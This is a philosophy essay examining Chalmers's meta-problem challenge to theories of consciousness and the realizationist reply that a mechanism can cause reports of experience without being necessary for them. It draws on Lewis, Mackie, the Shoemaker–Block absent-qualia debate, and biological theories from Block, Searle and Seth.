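# Realizationism and the meta-problem challenge: mechanisms that cause reports of consciousness without being necessary for them

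## The meta-problem and the demand it makes on theories of consciousness

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. Most people credit waking humans with it, many would extend it to bats and cats, and few would extend it to trees or rocks. Only some mental states have it. Seeing a bright red square feels like something, and so does being in pain, but believing that Paris is in France seems to feel like nothing while the believer is thinking about something else. Researchers disagree about what physical mechanism consciousness rests on. In 2018, the philosopher David Chalmers set out a test for their theories based on what causes people to say what they do about their own experience. Several prominent theories seem to fail this test, and realizationism is a defense of them.

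### The hard problem and the easy problems

The background to the test is Chalmers's distinction in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) between the easy problems of consciousness and the hard one. The easy problems concern functions, which are causal roles in producing behaviour, such as telling stimuli apart, bringing information together, and retrieving and reporting information about one's own inner states. To explain a function, a scientist finds a neural or computational mechanism that performs it. These problems are "easy" in the sense that the kind of answer wanted is clear, though Chalmers guessed that the details would take a century or two of work.

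The hard problem is to explain why any of this processing comes with experience. Chalmers contrasts it with a question about genetics. Someone who accepts the full story of how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has shown how DNA is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". It is no such mistake to ask why there is something it is like to be a brain, even after accepting the full story of how that brain discriminates, integrates and reports information.

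Some materialists deny that any further question remains. Daniel Dennett compared the hard problem to an imaginary "hard problem of life" that biology would have dissolved long ago. Chalmers answered in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, a reply to 26 commentaries on the 1995 paper, that the vitalists had always wanted to know how mere matter could perform functions such as reproduction and adaptation, so explaining those functions was bound to satisfy them. He also admitted that his arguments assume that experience exists and is distinct from any function. A reader who rejects that assumption will find little of importance in what follows, because the test concerns theories on which consciousness is real.

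### The meta-problem

People talk about consciousness, and talk is behaviour. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, uses the term "phenomenal report" for anything said about consciousness, down to mundane remarks like "I am feeling pain now". Problem reports are the narrower class in which people express a sense that consciousness is specially hard to explain, or that it could not be physical. Behind the reports lie dispositions to judge and speak in these ways, and he calls these problem intuitions. The central ones fall into four groups:

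- explanatory intuitions, for instance that an account of behaviour would leave consciousness unexplained;
- metaphysical intuitions, for instance that consciousness is non-physical;
- knowledge intuitions, for instance that nobody can know what it is like to be a bat without being one;
- modal intuitions about what is possible, for instance that a physical copy of a person might have no experience at all.

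The meta-problem of consciousness is the problem of explaining why we think consciousness poses a hard problem. In practice that means explaining the problem intuitions.

Researchers have not yet established how many people have these intuitions. Chalmers could cite little directly relevant work. One example is a 2018 study by Gottlieb and Lombrozo, whose subjects judged phenomena tied to subjective experience and privileged access to be relatively hard for science to explain. In a survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers ran with David Bourget, 56 per cent endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27 per cent rejected it, so the intuition that consciousness is non-physical is far from universal, at least on reflection. He assumes that the intuitions have some widely shared basis and says he would welcome research that tests this. The test for theories of consciousness depends on this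 assumption less than one might expect, because it applies to judgments about consciousness in general, and reports of pain or colour are common.

The meta-problem is one of the easy problems. Problem reports are human behaviour, so if all human behaviour has a physical and functional explanation, these reports have one too, and finding it is ordinary work for psychology and neuroscience. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) similarly considers it the easier problem, because a solution has to account for what people say and do but not for why experience is the way it is. There is no agreed solution yet. In 2018, Chalmers reviewed more than a dozen proposals and found none sufficient. His own preferred sketch is roughly that our introspective models represent us as standing in simple, primitive relations to simple, primitive qualities. He conceded that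 this is in some respects closer to a fuller description of what needs explaining than to an explanation.

### Explanations that leave consciousness out

Chalmers asks for a topic-neutral solution to the meta-problem, meaning one that does not mention consciousness or any equivalent notion such as awareness or qualia. Without this restriction, one could answer that people find consciousness puzzling because it is puzzling and they have noticed. That answer may be true, but an explanation of the reports would then have to include an explanation of consciousness, so solving the easy problem would require solving the hard one. It would also beg the question against illusionists, who hold that consciousness, or some property it seems to have, is an introspective illusion.

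The reports then need a neutral description too. "We have special properties that are hard to explain in physical terms" is sufficient, because it does not specify that the properties are those of consciousness. Philosophers who think that all judgments involve consciousness can treat the thing to be explained as a mere propensity to make certain noises and marks.

A topic-neutral explanation of our reports of consciousness, if there is one, would not show that consciousness has no part in causing them. Chalmers explains why with an analogy. A computational explanation of human behaviour describes a pattern of states and transitions without mentioning neurons. Neurons still cause our behaviour, because they realize the computation, which means that they fill the roles it describes. An explanation can therefore be good but incomplete, and it may omit what makes the process run. Consciousness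 might likewise realize the processes that a topic-neutral explanation describes, even though the explanation does not mention consciousness.

### The challenge

Here, a realist about consciousness is anyone who thinks it exists and is not an illusion. Chalmers argues that a realist should expect the hard problem and the meta-problem to have connected answers. Let M be the mechanism that a theory identifies as the basis of consciousness. His argument runs as follows.

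1. If consciousness is real, our judgments about it systematically reflect its character. We judge as we do because consciousness, or at least its basis, is the way it is.
2. So the mechanism that is the basis of consciousness should play a central role in bringing those judgments about.
3. If M plays no role in bringing them about, or only a minimal one, that is a reason to doubt that M is the basis of consciousness.

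The meta-problem challenge requires anyone who proposes M to show how M plays a central role in bringing about judgments about consciousness.

The argument depends heavily on its first step, which Chalmers supports mainly by pointing out how odd the alternative would be. If the mechanisms responsible for pain had little or nothing to do with our saying that we are in pain, we would need some other explanation of why the words fit the pain, and it is hard to think of a good one. This is a plausibility argument; it is logically possible for experience and talk about experience to be independent of each other. The second step does not require M to explain the judgments alone, since some further introspective process presumably has to detect the conscious state and turn it into a judgment. But "central" has no exact definition, and much of the later argument is about what makes a cause central.

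Chalmers demands that the mechanism of consciousness, rather than consciousness itself, play the central role because, as he explains in a footnote, many scientific theories leave the relation between the two unclear. Integrated information theory and global workspace theory, for example, each have versions that fit materialism, dualism, or epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects. A demand about mechanisms applies whichever of these is true. Even someone who thinks experience is a non-physical by-product of the mechanism can be asked whether that mechanism helps produce the reports.

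Chalmers claims only that the meta-problem poses a prima facie challenge to integrated information theory, one that gives some reason to doubt the theory and raises a question that needs an answer. He says that he has no knockdown argument and that the theory's advocates could respond in various ways.

### The coherence test of 1990

Chalmers had proposed the idea almost thirty years earlier in *Consciousness and Cognition*, a paper he wrote in January 1990 and left unpublished because he was never quite happy with it. There he set a "Coherence Test" for any completed theory of mind. Such a theory must explain both why we are conscious and why we claim and think that we are, and the two explanations must cohere. He left "cohere" undefined, preferring to let its meaning emerge case by case. His reason for wanting the test was the same as in 2018. If the two explanations had nothing to do with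 each other, what we say about consciousness would match the facts at best by coincidence, and he thought it would then be better to give up and call the mystery an illusion.

The early version of the argument reaches a stronger conclusion than the 2018 version, which offers only a reason for doubt. Chalmers originally thought it nearly indisputable that we claim to be conscious because of functional properties of the brain, so that anything with those properties would make the same kind of claims. He then argued that if consciousness came from low-level biochemistry as such, roughly the position he attributed to John Searle and Ned Block, the reason we are conscious would be largely independent of the reason we say we are. He concluded that any theory that allows "functional zombies", beings with our functional organization but no experience, is fundamentally incoherent.

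The 1990 test is also more demanding, because it requires a solution to the hard problem. A theorist can meet the later challenge by showing that M helps to produce the reports, without explaining why M should come with experience.

### Which theories do well

A test of this sort would be welcome. In their review *Unpacking the Complexities of Consciousness*, Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), who are proponents of five leading theories, concede that research has not yet converged on any one of them and that the field is significantly polarized.

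Global workspace theory answers the meta-problem fairly well. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the contents of consciousness are the contents of a central workspace, which broadcasts information to the brain's many specialized, unconscious processors. Plausibly, a person can report information only if it is globally available in this way, which would put the workspace in the causal path of every report. The answer is incomplete, as Chalmers points out, because broadcasting information does not explain why anyone should find having it puzzling. The theory accounts for "I see red" more readily than for "I can't see how seeing red could be physical".

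Higher-order theories are in a similar position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, they hold that a mental state is conscious because of a higher-order representation of it, such as the thought that one is in that state. Any introspective report requires representations of this kind, so the proposed mechanism again plays a role in producing the reports. But Chalmers relays an objection from Alvin Goldman. A thought about my pain might explain why I report the pain, but to report it *as conscious*, I would seem to need a thought about that thought, which the theory's basic mechanism does not supply. Higher-order theories, too, leave the sense of puzzlement unexplained.

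Both kinds of theorist therefore need to explain problem reports more fully, but neither has to explain how the mechanism could be involved in reporting. Biological theories and integrated information theory seem to face a harder problem, because they allow that a conscious being could have a functional duplicate that is not conscious.

### Functional duplicates

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a system's functional organization by the number of its components, the possible states of each, and how those states change and produce outputs. Each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on inputs from outside, and the system's outputs depend on the components' states. The definition leaves out what the components are made of. Two systems are functional duplicates (he says "isomorphs") if they share such an organization,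 described in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do, and are in corresponding states at the time. The standard example is a brain in which each neuron has been replaced by a silicon chip that performs precisely the same local function. This system answers every question as the original would have, including questions about its experience.

Chalmers argues in that paper that the silicon system would have the same experiences as the original. The theories discussed here imply, or at least allow, that it would not. On a biological theory such as Block's, consciousness may depend on something specific to living nervous tissue, which a silicon duplicate would lack. Integrated information theory identifies the basis of consciousness with integrated information, or Φ, which measures how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts. Systems that behave alike can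 differ in Φ. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, therefore conclude that a digital computer could match our behaviour, or even faithfully simulate a human brain, and still "experience next to nothing".

Critics of integrated information theory have objected to the same feature on grounds of testability. They argue that if altering a mechanism could remove consciousness and leave every outward response unchanged, no experiment that relies on responses could show that the mechanism matters. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that this debate extends to recurrent processing theory, which locates consciousness in feedback activity within sensory cortex. The meta-problem challenge is about explanation, so it would remain even if someone found a way to test such theories.

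The difficulty arises when we compare a person whose brain has M with a functional duplicate who lacks it. According to the theory, the person is conscious and the duplicate is not, or barely is. Both say that they are in pain when someone steps on their foot, and both say that they cannot see how a physical thing could feel pain. Because they share a functional organization, there is arguably an explanation of these reports that applies equally to both and refers only to that organization, not to M. So M seems to play no essential role in explaining the reports, even in the person who has it, which is some reason to doubt that M is the basis of consciousness. The realizationist rejects the inference from the claim that the reports could have occurred without M to the claim that M is not central to producing them where it is present.

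## The realizationist reply: a cause that is not needed everywhere

In one sentence of a footnote, Chalmers suggests that a defender of a biological theory, or of integrated information theory, could say that M causes reports of consciousness, at least in systems that have M, without being necessary for them. The silicon duplicate then shows only that something other than M could have produced the same words. The defender can accept this, because M could still play the central role in humans that the challenge requires.

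The footnote presents this as a version of realizationism. But in the main text, realizationism is a view about consciousness itself, while the footnote is about the mechanism. Conflating the two makes the reply look stronger than it is.

### Six reactions to the meta-problem

Suppose that some topic-neutral processes, which Chalmers calls the meta-problem processes, explain why we find consciousness puzzling. He pictures them as lower-order states, such as perception and attention, and higher-order introspective states that represent the lower-order ones as special and primitive. He then lists six possible answers to how consciousness relates to these processes.

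1. Nihilism: there are no such processes, because our intuitions have no topic-neutral explanation.
2. Correlationism: consciousness accompanies the processes but does no causal work in them.
3. Realizationism: consciousness realizes the processes, or some of them, and so helps to cause their results.
4. Strong illusionism: consciousness does not exist, and the processes explain why it seems to.
5. Consciousness is the lower-order states, which introspection partly misrepresents.
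6. Consciousness is the higher-order states, so only creatures with the right introspective models have it.

Nihilism, correlationism and realizationism are broadly non-reductionist, and the other three are broadly reductionist, each with some element of illusion. But Chalmers allows that some reductionists can be realizationists. A materialist who thinks that consciousness is essentially biological, or that it is a quantum process, can say that it realizes the computations behind our intuitions. Among non-reductionists, the view suits panpsychists, who think that consciousness exists at the fundamental level of nature and may play a part in physical dynamics, and interactionist dualists, who think that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers himself is attracted to the idea that phenomenal consciousness realizes access consciousness, meaning the availability of information for report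 and for the control of action. Experience would then do the underlying causal work wherever information is available in this way. He admits that, on all of these views, it is hard to see how consciousness could play exactly the role required.

He still considers realizationism the most promising view for anyone who is not an illusionist. Its main attraction is that it makes experience a primary cause of what we say about it. Correlationists give that up, so they must explain why our intuitions should match an experience that had no part in forming them.

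Identifying consciousness with lower-order states also gives it a causal role, since those states cause the introspective ones. But a topic-neutral description already covers these states, so a functional duplicate has them too. Global workspace theorists hold roughly this position. The silicon duplicate has the same workspace, so on their view it is also conscious. Realizationism is useful to theorists who locate M below the level of the functional description, in whatever carries out the functions.

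### From mechanisms to consciousness

Realizationism about mechanisms is the claim in the footnote that M is not necessary for the reports but causes them in systems that have it. This claim neither implies nor follows from realizationism about consciousness, which is the claim in the list that experience itself causes the reports.

*The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (Block 2002) defines realization in terms of functional properties. A functional property is the property of having some other property with certain causes and effects. For example, a sleeping pill is dormitive because it has some property that causes sleep. In some pills that property is being a barbiturate, which therefore realizes dormitivity. Other pills could be dormitive because of different chemistry. Similarly, people have some state that bodily damage causes and that leads them to groan and say they are in pain. In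 humans, a neural state fills this role.

Suppose the neural state M fills the role and so causes the reports. An epiphenomenalist can accept this and treat the experience as a by-product of M. This view combines realizationism about mechanisms with correlationism about consciousness. It would meet the meta-problem challenge, which concerns only mechanisms, but the feeling of pain would play no part in causing someone to say "I am in pain".

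An argument from M to consciousness therefore needs a further premise about how the two are related. The simplest is that the experience is identical to M, in which case it has every effect that M has. A theorist who prefers not to claim identity can say that M constitutes the experience, or that M grounds it, meaning that the experience exists in virtue of M.

Block defines constitution in terms of realization, which suits the realizationist. If a neural state fills the causal role of pain in a person, it constitutes pain relative to playing that role. But it does not follow that whatever fills the role constitutes pain. An "ersatz" state could function as pain does but lack the feeling. So a biological theorist can say that the neurons in a person and the chips in her duplicate fill the same role, but that only the neurons constitute an experience by filling it.

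Constitution and grounding still leave a small gap, because the theorist must also assume that what M constitutes or grounds shares in M's effects. Everyday cases make this plausible. If a mass of moving water knocks a swimmer over, so does the wave that the water makes up. Philosophers who think that a complete physical cause rules out any other cause of the same effect will reject the assumption, so for them the relation must be identity.

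One can also be a realizationist about consciousness without any such M. An interactionist dualist thinks that experience helps drive the brain's processes and that nothing physical constitutes it. But the theories that face the challenge from functional duplicates start with a physical mechanism, so their defenders have to argue from M towards experience. How far they need to go depends on the objection. The footnote's claim about M would meet the challenge, but to answer the worry that our reports would be true only by luck, they would need the claim about experience, since experience is what the reports are about.

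### Causing an effect without being necessary for it

Suppose someone steps on Ana's foot and she says "I am in pain". A group of neurons fires and sends a signal to the muscles of her throat and mouth, which produce the words. For simplicity, let M be the firing of those neurons.

David Lewis proposed a test for causes in his 1973 paper *Causation*. When two separate events have both occurred, one depends causally on the other if the first would not have occurred without the second. To apply the test, we imagine a situation as similar as possible to the actual one, except that Ana's neurons do not fire. In that situation she says nothing, so her report depends on her neurons' firing. We do not have to imagine that someone has secretly rebuilt her brain out of silicon, which would differ far more from what actually happened.

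Ana's silicon duplicate says the same words when someone steps on its foot. It has no neurons, and by Lewis's test its report depends on its chips. So not every report of this kind needs neurons. But this fact about a kind of event doesn't change the result about Ana's particular report, which would not have happened without her neurons.

J. L. Mackie described the same pattern in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), using the example of a house fire that investigators attribute to a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down alone, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and the lack of a working sprinkler. A house fire does not require a short circuit either, since an overturned stove could also start one. But the short circuit was part of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the fire, and the rest of that set would not have sufficed without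 it. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Ana's neurons are an INUS condition for speech. They cannot produce it without intact nerves and a working larynx, but together with these they suffice for it, and the nerves and larynx would produce no speech if the neurons did not fire. This set is not necessary for speech, because the duplicate's chips belong to a different set that also suffices.

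So far the neurons have been necessary for Ana's report in the circumstances, though not for reports in general. But a cause need not be necessary even in the circumstances. Suppose a surgeon has given Ana a standby chip wired separately to her speech muscles. Shortly after anything presses on her foot, the chip checks whether the neurons have fired. It shuts down until the next time if they have, and otherwise sends a signal that makes her say "I am in pain". Today the neurons fire, the chip shuts down, and Ana speaks. If the neurons had not fired, she would have said the same words at almost the same moment. Her report no longer depends on them, but they clearly caused it, since the chip only checked whether they had fired.

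Lewis's account handles cases like this because it requires only a chain of dependence between cause and effect, not direct dependence. The signal in Ana's nerve, halfway to her mouth, depends on her neurons, since the chip would have used its own wire. Her words depend on that signal, because if it had died out at that point, the chip would already have shut down and she would have said nothing. A chain of dependence therefore runs from the neurons to the words, and the neurons count as a cause. Mackie's account gives the same result. The rival set of conditions, which includes the chip's signal, also includes silent neurons. Ana's neurons were not silent, so that set was never complete.

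Lewis's answer depends on the chip shutting down early. A chip that waited until the last moment and stepped in whenever the words failed to arrive would also have covered for a signal lost in the nerve, which breaks the chain. Such cases helped persuade Lewis to revise his account more than once. Philosophers generally treat them as a problem for the analysis and still believe that the neurons (or their equivalents in other examples) are causes.

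M can therefore cause a report without being necessary for it. This holds even if silicon could have caused a similar report, and even if something else in the same head would have caused that very report had M been absent.

This does not establish that M causes our reports. The example also made the case easier by treating M as a whole event, the firing of some neurons. Theorists more often point to a feature of brain activity, such as its occurring in living tissue or having high Φ. Ana would fall silent without the firing, but she would speak as before if the same pattern of firing occurred in cells that lacked the feature. Critics who say that the structure of the process explains the reports, rather than the material that carries it, think the second comparison is the one that matters.

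### Shoemaker and Block on absent qualia

Philosophers had a similar dispute in the 1970s and 1980s about functionalism and qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Functionalism is roughly the view that a state is pain because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. In 1972, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor tentatively raised the possibility that two states might share all these relations although only one of them felt like anything. A functionalist would have to say that an organism in the state without feeling was in pain while feeling nothing, which Block and Fodor found unacceptable.

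Shoemaker (1975) gave the functionalist answer in *Functionalism and Qualia*. Pain makes people wince and believe that something is wrong with their bodies. It also tends to make them believe that they feel a certain way. A state with all the causal relations of pain would have this tendency too, so anyone in it would sincerely believe that they felt something nasty. What entitles the rest of us to think our own case is different, if our behaviour and introspective beliefs would be the same even if we felt nothing?

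According to Shoemaker, a brain scan would not help. It might show that the duplicate lacks some physical state that we are always in when we think we are in pain. But we would still need a reason to believe that our state is the one with the feeling, and our only evidence is behaviour and introspection, both of which the duplicate matches.

His argument, in the form that Block later gave it, is short.

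1. If a state without felt quality could have the same causal role as pain, then the felt quality of pain is entirely independent of pain's causal powers.
2. A feature that is entirely independent of a state's causal powers is unknowable.
3. We know the felt quality of our pains.
4. So no state without felt quality could have the same causal role as pain.

The second premise assumes a causal theory of knowledge, on which we can know about something only if it makes a difference to what happens. Shoemaker acknowledges this assumption but denies relying on verificationism, the doctrine that a claim nobody could check has no meaning. He concludes that a functional duplicate without qualia is logically impossible, not merely contrary to the laws of nature. But he thinks a functionalist can accept the possibility of inverted qualia, as when one person's experience of red is like another's experience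 of green.

Chalmers disagrees about logical possibility. In *Self-Ascription Without Qualia* he sides with Alvin Goldman, who argued that we can coherently imagine a system with our functional organization and no qualia, whether or not one could exist. This is compatible with Chalmers's view that a silicon duplicate would in fact be conscious. Biological theories and integrated information theory make a stronger claim, because they allow that someone might actually build an unconscious duplicate.

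The meta-problem challenge starts from a similar pair of speakers, but Shoemaker concludes that the duplicate has feelings, while the challenge casts doubt on the theory that denies them. Shoemaker's premises also concern possibility and causation, as Chalmers notes, whereas arguments from the meta-problem concern what explains our beliefs. Still, both arguments rely on an inference from what happens in a duplicate to what a feature contributes in us, and Block attacked that inference.

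Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, accepts that we know what our pains feel like and does not dispute a reasonable causal theory of knowledge, but he rejects the first premise. His example of a duplicate is a body that looks like yours but has a cavity in its head. Inside is a little man with a bank of lights for the body's sensory inputs, buttons for its movements, and an enormous table of instructions that describes your functional organization. The man writes the number of the current state on a blackboard, looks at the lights, finds the matching entry in the table, presses the buttons it specifies, and writes down the next number. The body then behaves as you would. When you have a headache and call for aspirin, the body calls for aspirin too, although the man inside need not have a headache or even understand English. If the body feels nothing, it is in what Block calls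 ersatz pain.

Even if a functional duplicate of you could lack qualia, that would not show that your headache has no effects. Block compares qualia to the fluid in a hydraulic computer. An electrical computer could be functionally identical and contain no fluid, but it would be absurd to conclude that the fluid makes no difference to how the hydraulic computer works. Similarly, a spring matters in a mousetrap that has one, even though some mousetraps have none. Block thinks that Shoemaker instead pictured qualia as being like the colour of the wires in a computer that nobody can open. The wires could have been green instead of red without affecting anything, so nobody could ever find out their colour. A believer in absent qualia can reject that picture and say that qualia are like the fluid.

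Block traces the problem to an ambiguity in the phrase "entirely independent of the causal powers". On the stronger reading, pain itself could lose its felt quality and still have all the same effects. On the weaker reading, some other state without that quality could have all those effects. Block is willing to grant that we could not know about the quality if it were independent in the stronger sense, but the possibility of ersatz pain supports only the weaker claim. If Shoemaker meant the weaker claim throughout, his second premise is that we cannot know about a feature whenever some other state could have the same effects without it, and Block denies this.

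Functionalists can easily miss the difference. If pain is the state with a certain causal role, then no state other than pain could have that role. But Shoemaker was defending functionalism, so he could not assume it. Realizationism about mechanisms has the same structure as Block's position. Its defender accepts that something else could play M's causal role, but denies that our reports could continue if M were removed without being replaced.

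Shoemaker held to his conclusion in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, his 1981 rejoinder to Block. He says that anyone who grants that a state without felt quality could be functionally equivalent to pain has accepted that functionalism fails as a general philosophy of mind. Block would not object. He had pointed out that even his modest claim, if true, would refute functionalism, since the little man's system would have the functional state without the pain. The realizationist reply, when used to defend a theory that allows unconscious duplicates, likewise requires rejecting functionalism about consciousness, so functionalists about consciousness cannot use it, though they also have no need to.

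Block's reply leaves part of Shoemaker's sceptical question unanswered. Even if the felt quality of Ana's pain causes her belief that she is in pain, her duplicate is just as sure that it is in pain. How can Ana tell that she is the one with the felt pain? Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, puts the worry in terms of access. If Ana can reach only her beliefs about her experience, and the duplicate shares those beliefs, then her experience is screened off from her. The question concerns Ana's evidence, and identifying the cause of her belief does not obviously answer it.

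One might say that a belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, and that Ana's does. Macpherson finds this too weak because it implies only that we know about our experiences if certain outside conditions hold, and she thinks we know about them unconditionally. She proposes instead that introspecting a real experience and seeming to introspect an absent one are different in kind, even when both lead to the same confident words. She cites a real case, Anton's syndrome, in which blind people claim that they can see, and takes this as evidence that introspection can be wrong about whether an experience is there. A realizationist could adopt her account, but it goes beyond the claim that M causes the reports.

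Shoemaker has a strong case against idle qualia. If we know about our experiences only through their effects, then experiences must have effects, which is a serious problem for an epiphenomenalist who accepts a causal theory of knowledge. Block showed that the possibility of a duplicate without qualia would not make our own qualia idle. He did not claim to have shown that such duplicates are possible, and he warned that intuitions about the little man are easy to manipulate and that the system seems to lack thoughts as much as feelings. He also showed only that qualia may have effects in us, not that they do. An engineer can easily settle whether the fluid in a hydraulic computer has effects by tracing how it moves the parts. For the realizationist reply to succeed, a biological theorist or a defender of integrated information theory would have to do something similar for M, by finding what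 it does in the brain that leads to the report.

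## Biological theories: living tissue as the cause of our reports

Biological theories of consciousness hold that nothing can have experiences unless it has certain biological states. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* calls this the biological requirement, meaning that it holds at least as a law of nature. To use the realizationist reply, a proponent of such a theory has to show that living tissue causes our reports of consciousness. Whether it does depends on what the proponent means by "living tissue".

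Some biological theorists do not need the reply. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel describes a version of the view on which familiar kinds of computer cannot reach some functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires, perhaps because they have no metabolism. Such a computer would not be anyone's functional duplicate, so it would not raise the problem. He also complains that biological theorists often leave it unclear which property animals have that computers lack, or why it matters. Ned Block, John Searle and Anil Seth each give a different answer.

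### Three accounts of what the biology contributes

Chalmers's example of a biological theory is Block's *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness* (2009), which compares the biological approach with global workspace and higher-order theories. Block's case for the biological approach starts with a doubt that functional organization is enough for consciousness. Besides the little man with the table of instructions, he imagined a billion people in China, each with a two-way radio, who together act as the brain of an artificial body. For an hour or so, this system could be functionally equivalent to you, but Block thinks there is at least an initial doubt about whether it feels anything. Pautz and Stoljar quote the example in *Introduction: Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*.

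If the doubt is justified, something besides function matters, and Block looks for it in the creatures we already believe to be conscious. Their nervous systems are electrochemical, meaning that electrical signals travel along neurons and chemicals carry most signals across the gaps between them. Closer To Truth's *Block's Biological Reductionism* quotes Block calling this shared electrochemical nature "an example of a candidate" for what consciousness is in the brain, though he does not claim to have shown that it is the right one.

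Block developed the idea in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026). He separates the computational roles in a brain from the "subcomputational" processes that fill them. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about the paper, he argues that many theories overlook the possibility that consciousness needs these biological processes. The processes could also be called computational, since an ion channel that opens and closes is a sort of switch. Block admits that this is open to dispute, but he thinks that at some lower level there is something that is not computational.

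Block does not seem to think the particular molecules matter. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed him about the paper on the *Mindscape* podcast, describes him as open to different chemical reactions supporting consciousness if they carried out the same sort of physiology. Block said in the interview that we may have machines with access consciousness and no phenomenal consciousness. He also called himself a physicalist, so he can connect M to experience by saying that the two are identical.

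Searle introduced the term "biological naturalism" for the view that the brain's lower-level processes cause consciousness, which is a higher-level feature of the brain. In his best-known argument that a program could not be enough, the Chinese Room (1980), someone who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives fluent answers without understanding them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, just as simulating digestion on a computer is not enough to digest anything, and that brains must have causal powers that programs lack.

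A critic can accept the point about digestion and still ask whether consciousness is like digestion. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly objects that a simulated process may differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so the physical difference does not show that biology is necessary. Searle also left it to neuroscience to discover which powers matter, so his M is largely a placeholder. But he did think that consciousness has effects even though it depends on neurons, just as a piston's solidity depends on its molecules and still helps to drive the engine.

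Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), uses Searle's term for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He has an argument for why life in particular should matter:

1. The brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its errors, and what we experience is its current best guess about their causes.
2. It makes similar predictions about the inside of the body, mainly to keep conditions there within safe limits. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad.
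3. Regulation of this kind extends down to single cells, including neurons, which constantly work to stay intact.
4. Living cells are autopoietic, meaning that they regenerate their own parts and boundaries. A car factory makes cars, but it does not make itself.

Seth finds no clear point in a brain where function stops and mere material begins. His M is the metabolic, self-maintaining activity of living matter, which he thinks need not be carbon-based. He connects perception with metabolism using the free energy principle, a mathematical account in which both minimize closely related quantities. He acknowledges that researchers still dispute the principle's larger claims, and that his own case "is not watertight".

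Some published replies attack this connection. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological view but thinks that extending predictive processing beyond perception is "probably a wrong turn". If he is right, a biological theorist needs another reason to think that metabolism matters to experience. *Steam-engine naturalism* also criticizes how Seth uses these ideas to restrict consciousness to living systems.

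In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects instead that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence* cites cases such as hybrids of evolved and engineered material as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. These objections count against the biological requirement more than against the realizationist reply. If a machine could also have M, then on Seth's view it might be conscious and its reports might be true. The reply is needed only for duplicates that lack M.

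### From a foot to a sentence

Chalmers says in his footnote that the reply will "perhaps" work for biological theories, whereas he finds it far from obvious how high Φ could cause reports. He does not explain why it might work for biological theories, but he describes the biological materialist as someone who thinks that consciousness realizes the computations behind our intuitions, which suggests a reason. If living tissue carries out a computation, it helps cause whatever the computation produces.

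When someone steps on Ana's foot, the pressure opens channels in the membranes of nerve endings, and positively charged ions flow in. If enough enter, nearby sodium channels open and let in more, which opens the next channels along, and so on up the fibre. This travelling change in voltage is called a spike. When it reaches the spinal cord, the fibre releases glutamate, which binds to receptors on the next neuron and opens channels there. Similar steps carry the signal through the brainstem and thalamus to the cortex.

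Nobody can yet describe in detail how activity in the cortex becomes a judgment that one is in pain, but the process involves neurons signalling to one another. The motor areas then drive brainstem cells that control the tongue and larynx. These cells release acetylcholine onto the muscles, and Ana says that her foot hurts.

A computational description of these events might be that unit B became active because unit A did. In Ana, B became active because glutamate from A opened channels in B's membrane. Without the glutamate or a substitute, B would have stayed inactive. Block's candidate is therefore involved at every stage from the nerve endings to the muscles, and it clearly causes her report. The same would be true of Searle's M if the powers he had in mind turn out to lie in neural signalling.

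### Carrying out a process and sustaining it

Metabolism's role in causing our reports is harder to determine. A neuron keeps more sodium outside its membrane than inside, and each spike uses up a little of the difference. Pumps in the membrane then restore it, using energy from metabolism. In 1955, Alan Hodgkin and Richard Keynes separated spiking from pumping in the giant nerve fibres of squid and cuttlefish by poisoning the fibres' metabolism. The poison almost stopped the fibres from pumping out sodium, but they could still conduct impulses using the difference that the pumps had already built up. Neurons in the brain would fail sooner because they are much smaller.

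The experiment suggests a distinction between carrying out a process and sustaining it. Sodium rushing into a neuron carries out a step of the computation, because that inflow is part of how the neuron becomes active. The pumps sustain the computation by keeping the neuron able to carry out such steps, as a power supply keeps a computer running. Chalmers does not draw this distinction, but his suggestion seems to depend on it, since only what carries out the computation realizes it. On this distinction, electrochemical signalling realizes the processes behind Ana's report, while metabolism and self-maintenance mostly sustain them.

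Seth would resist the division. He calls it "myopic" to treat the brain's biological activity as "simply an enabling condition" for computation, and he gives examples where the two are hard to separate. One is a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which suggests that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If a neuron fires for this reason, its metabolic state would directly cause a step in the computation, because the neurons it connects to receive the spike like any other.

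Seth also uses Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon replacement for the brain would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, in impractically many places. This is good evidence that brains are difficult to copy. But nitric oxide carries signals, so the example supports Block's candidate at least as well as Seth's.

Seth also cites the biochemist Nick Lane, who proposes that mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, generate electromagnetic fields strong enough to influence how neurons fire. If so, the chemistry of respiration would help shape neural signals from moment to moment.

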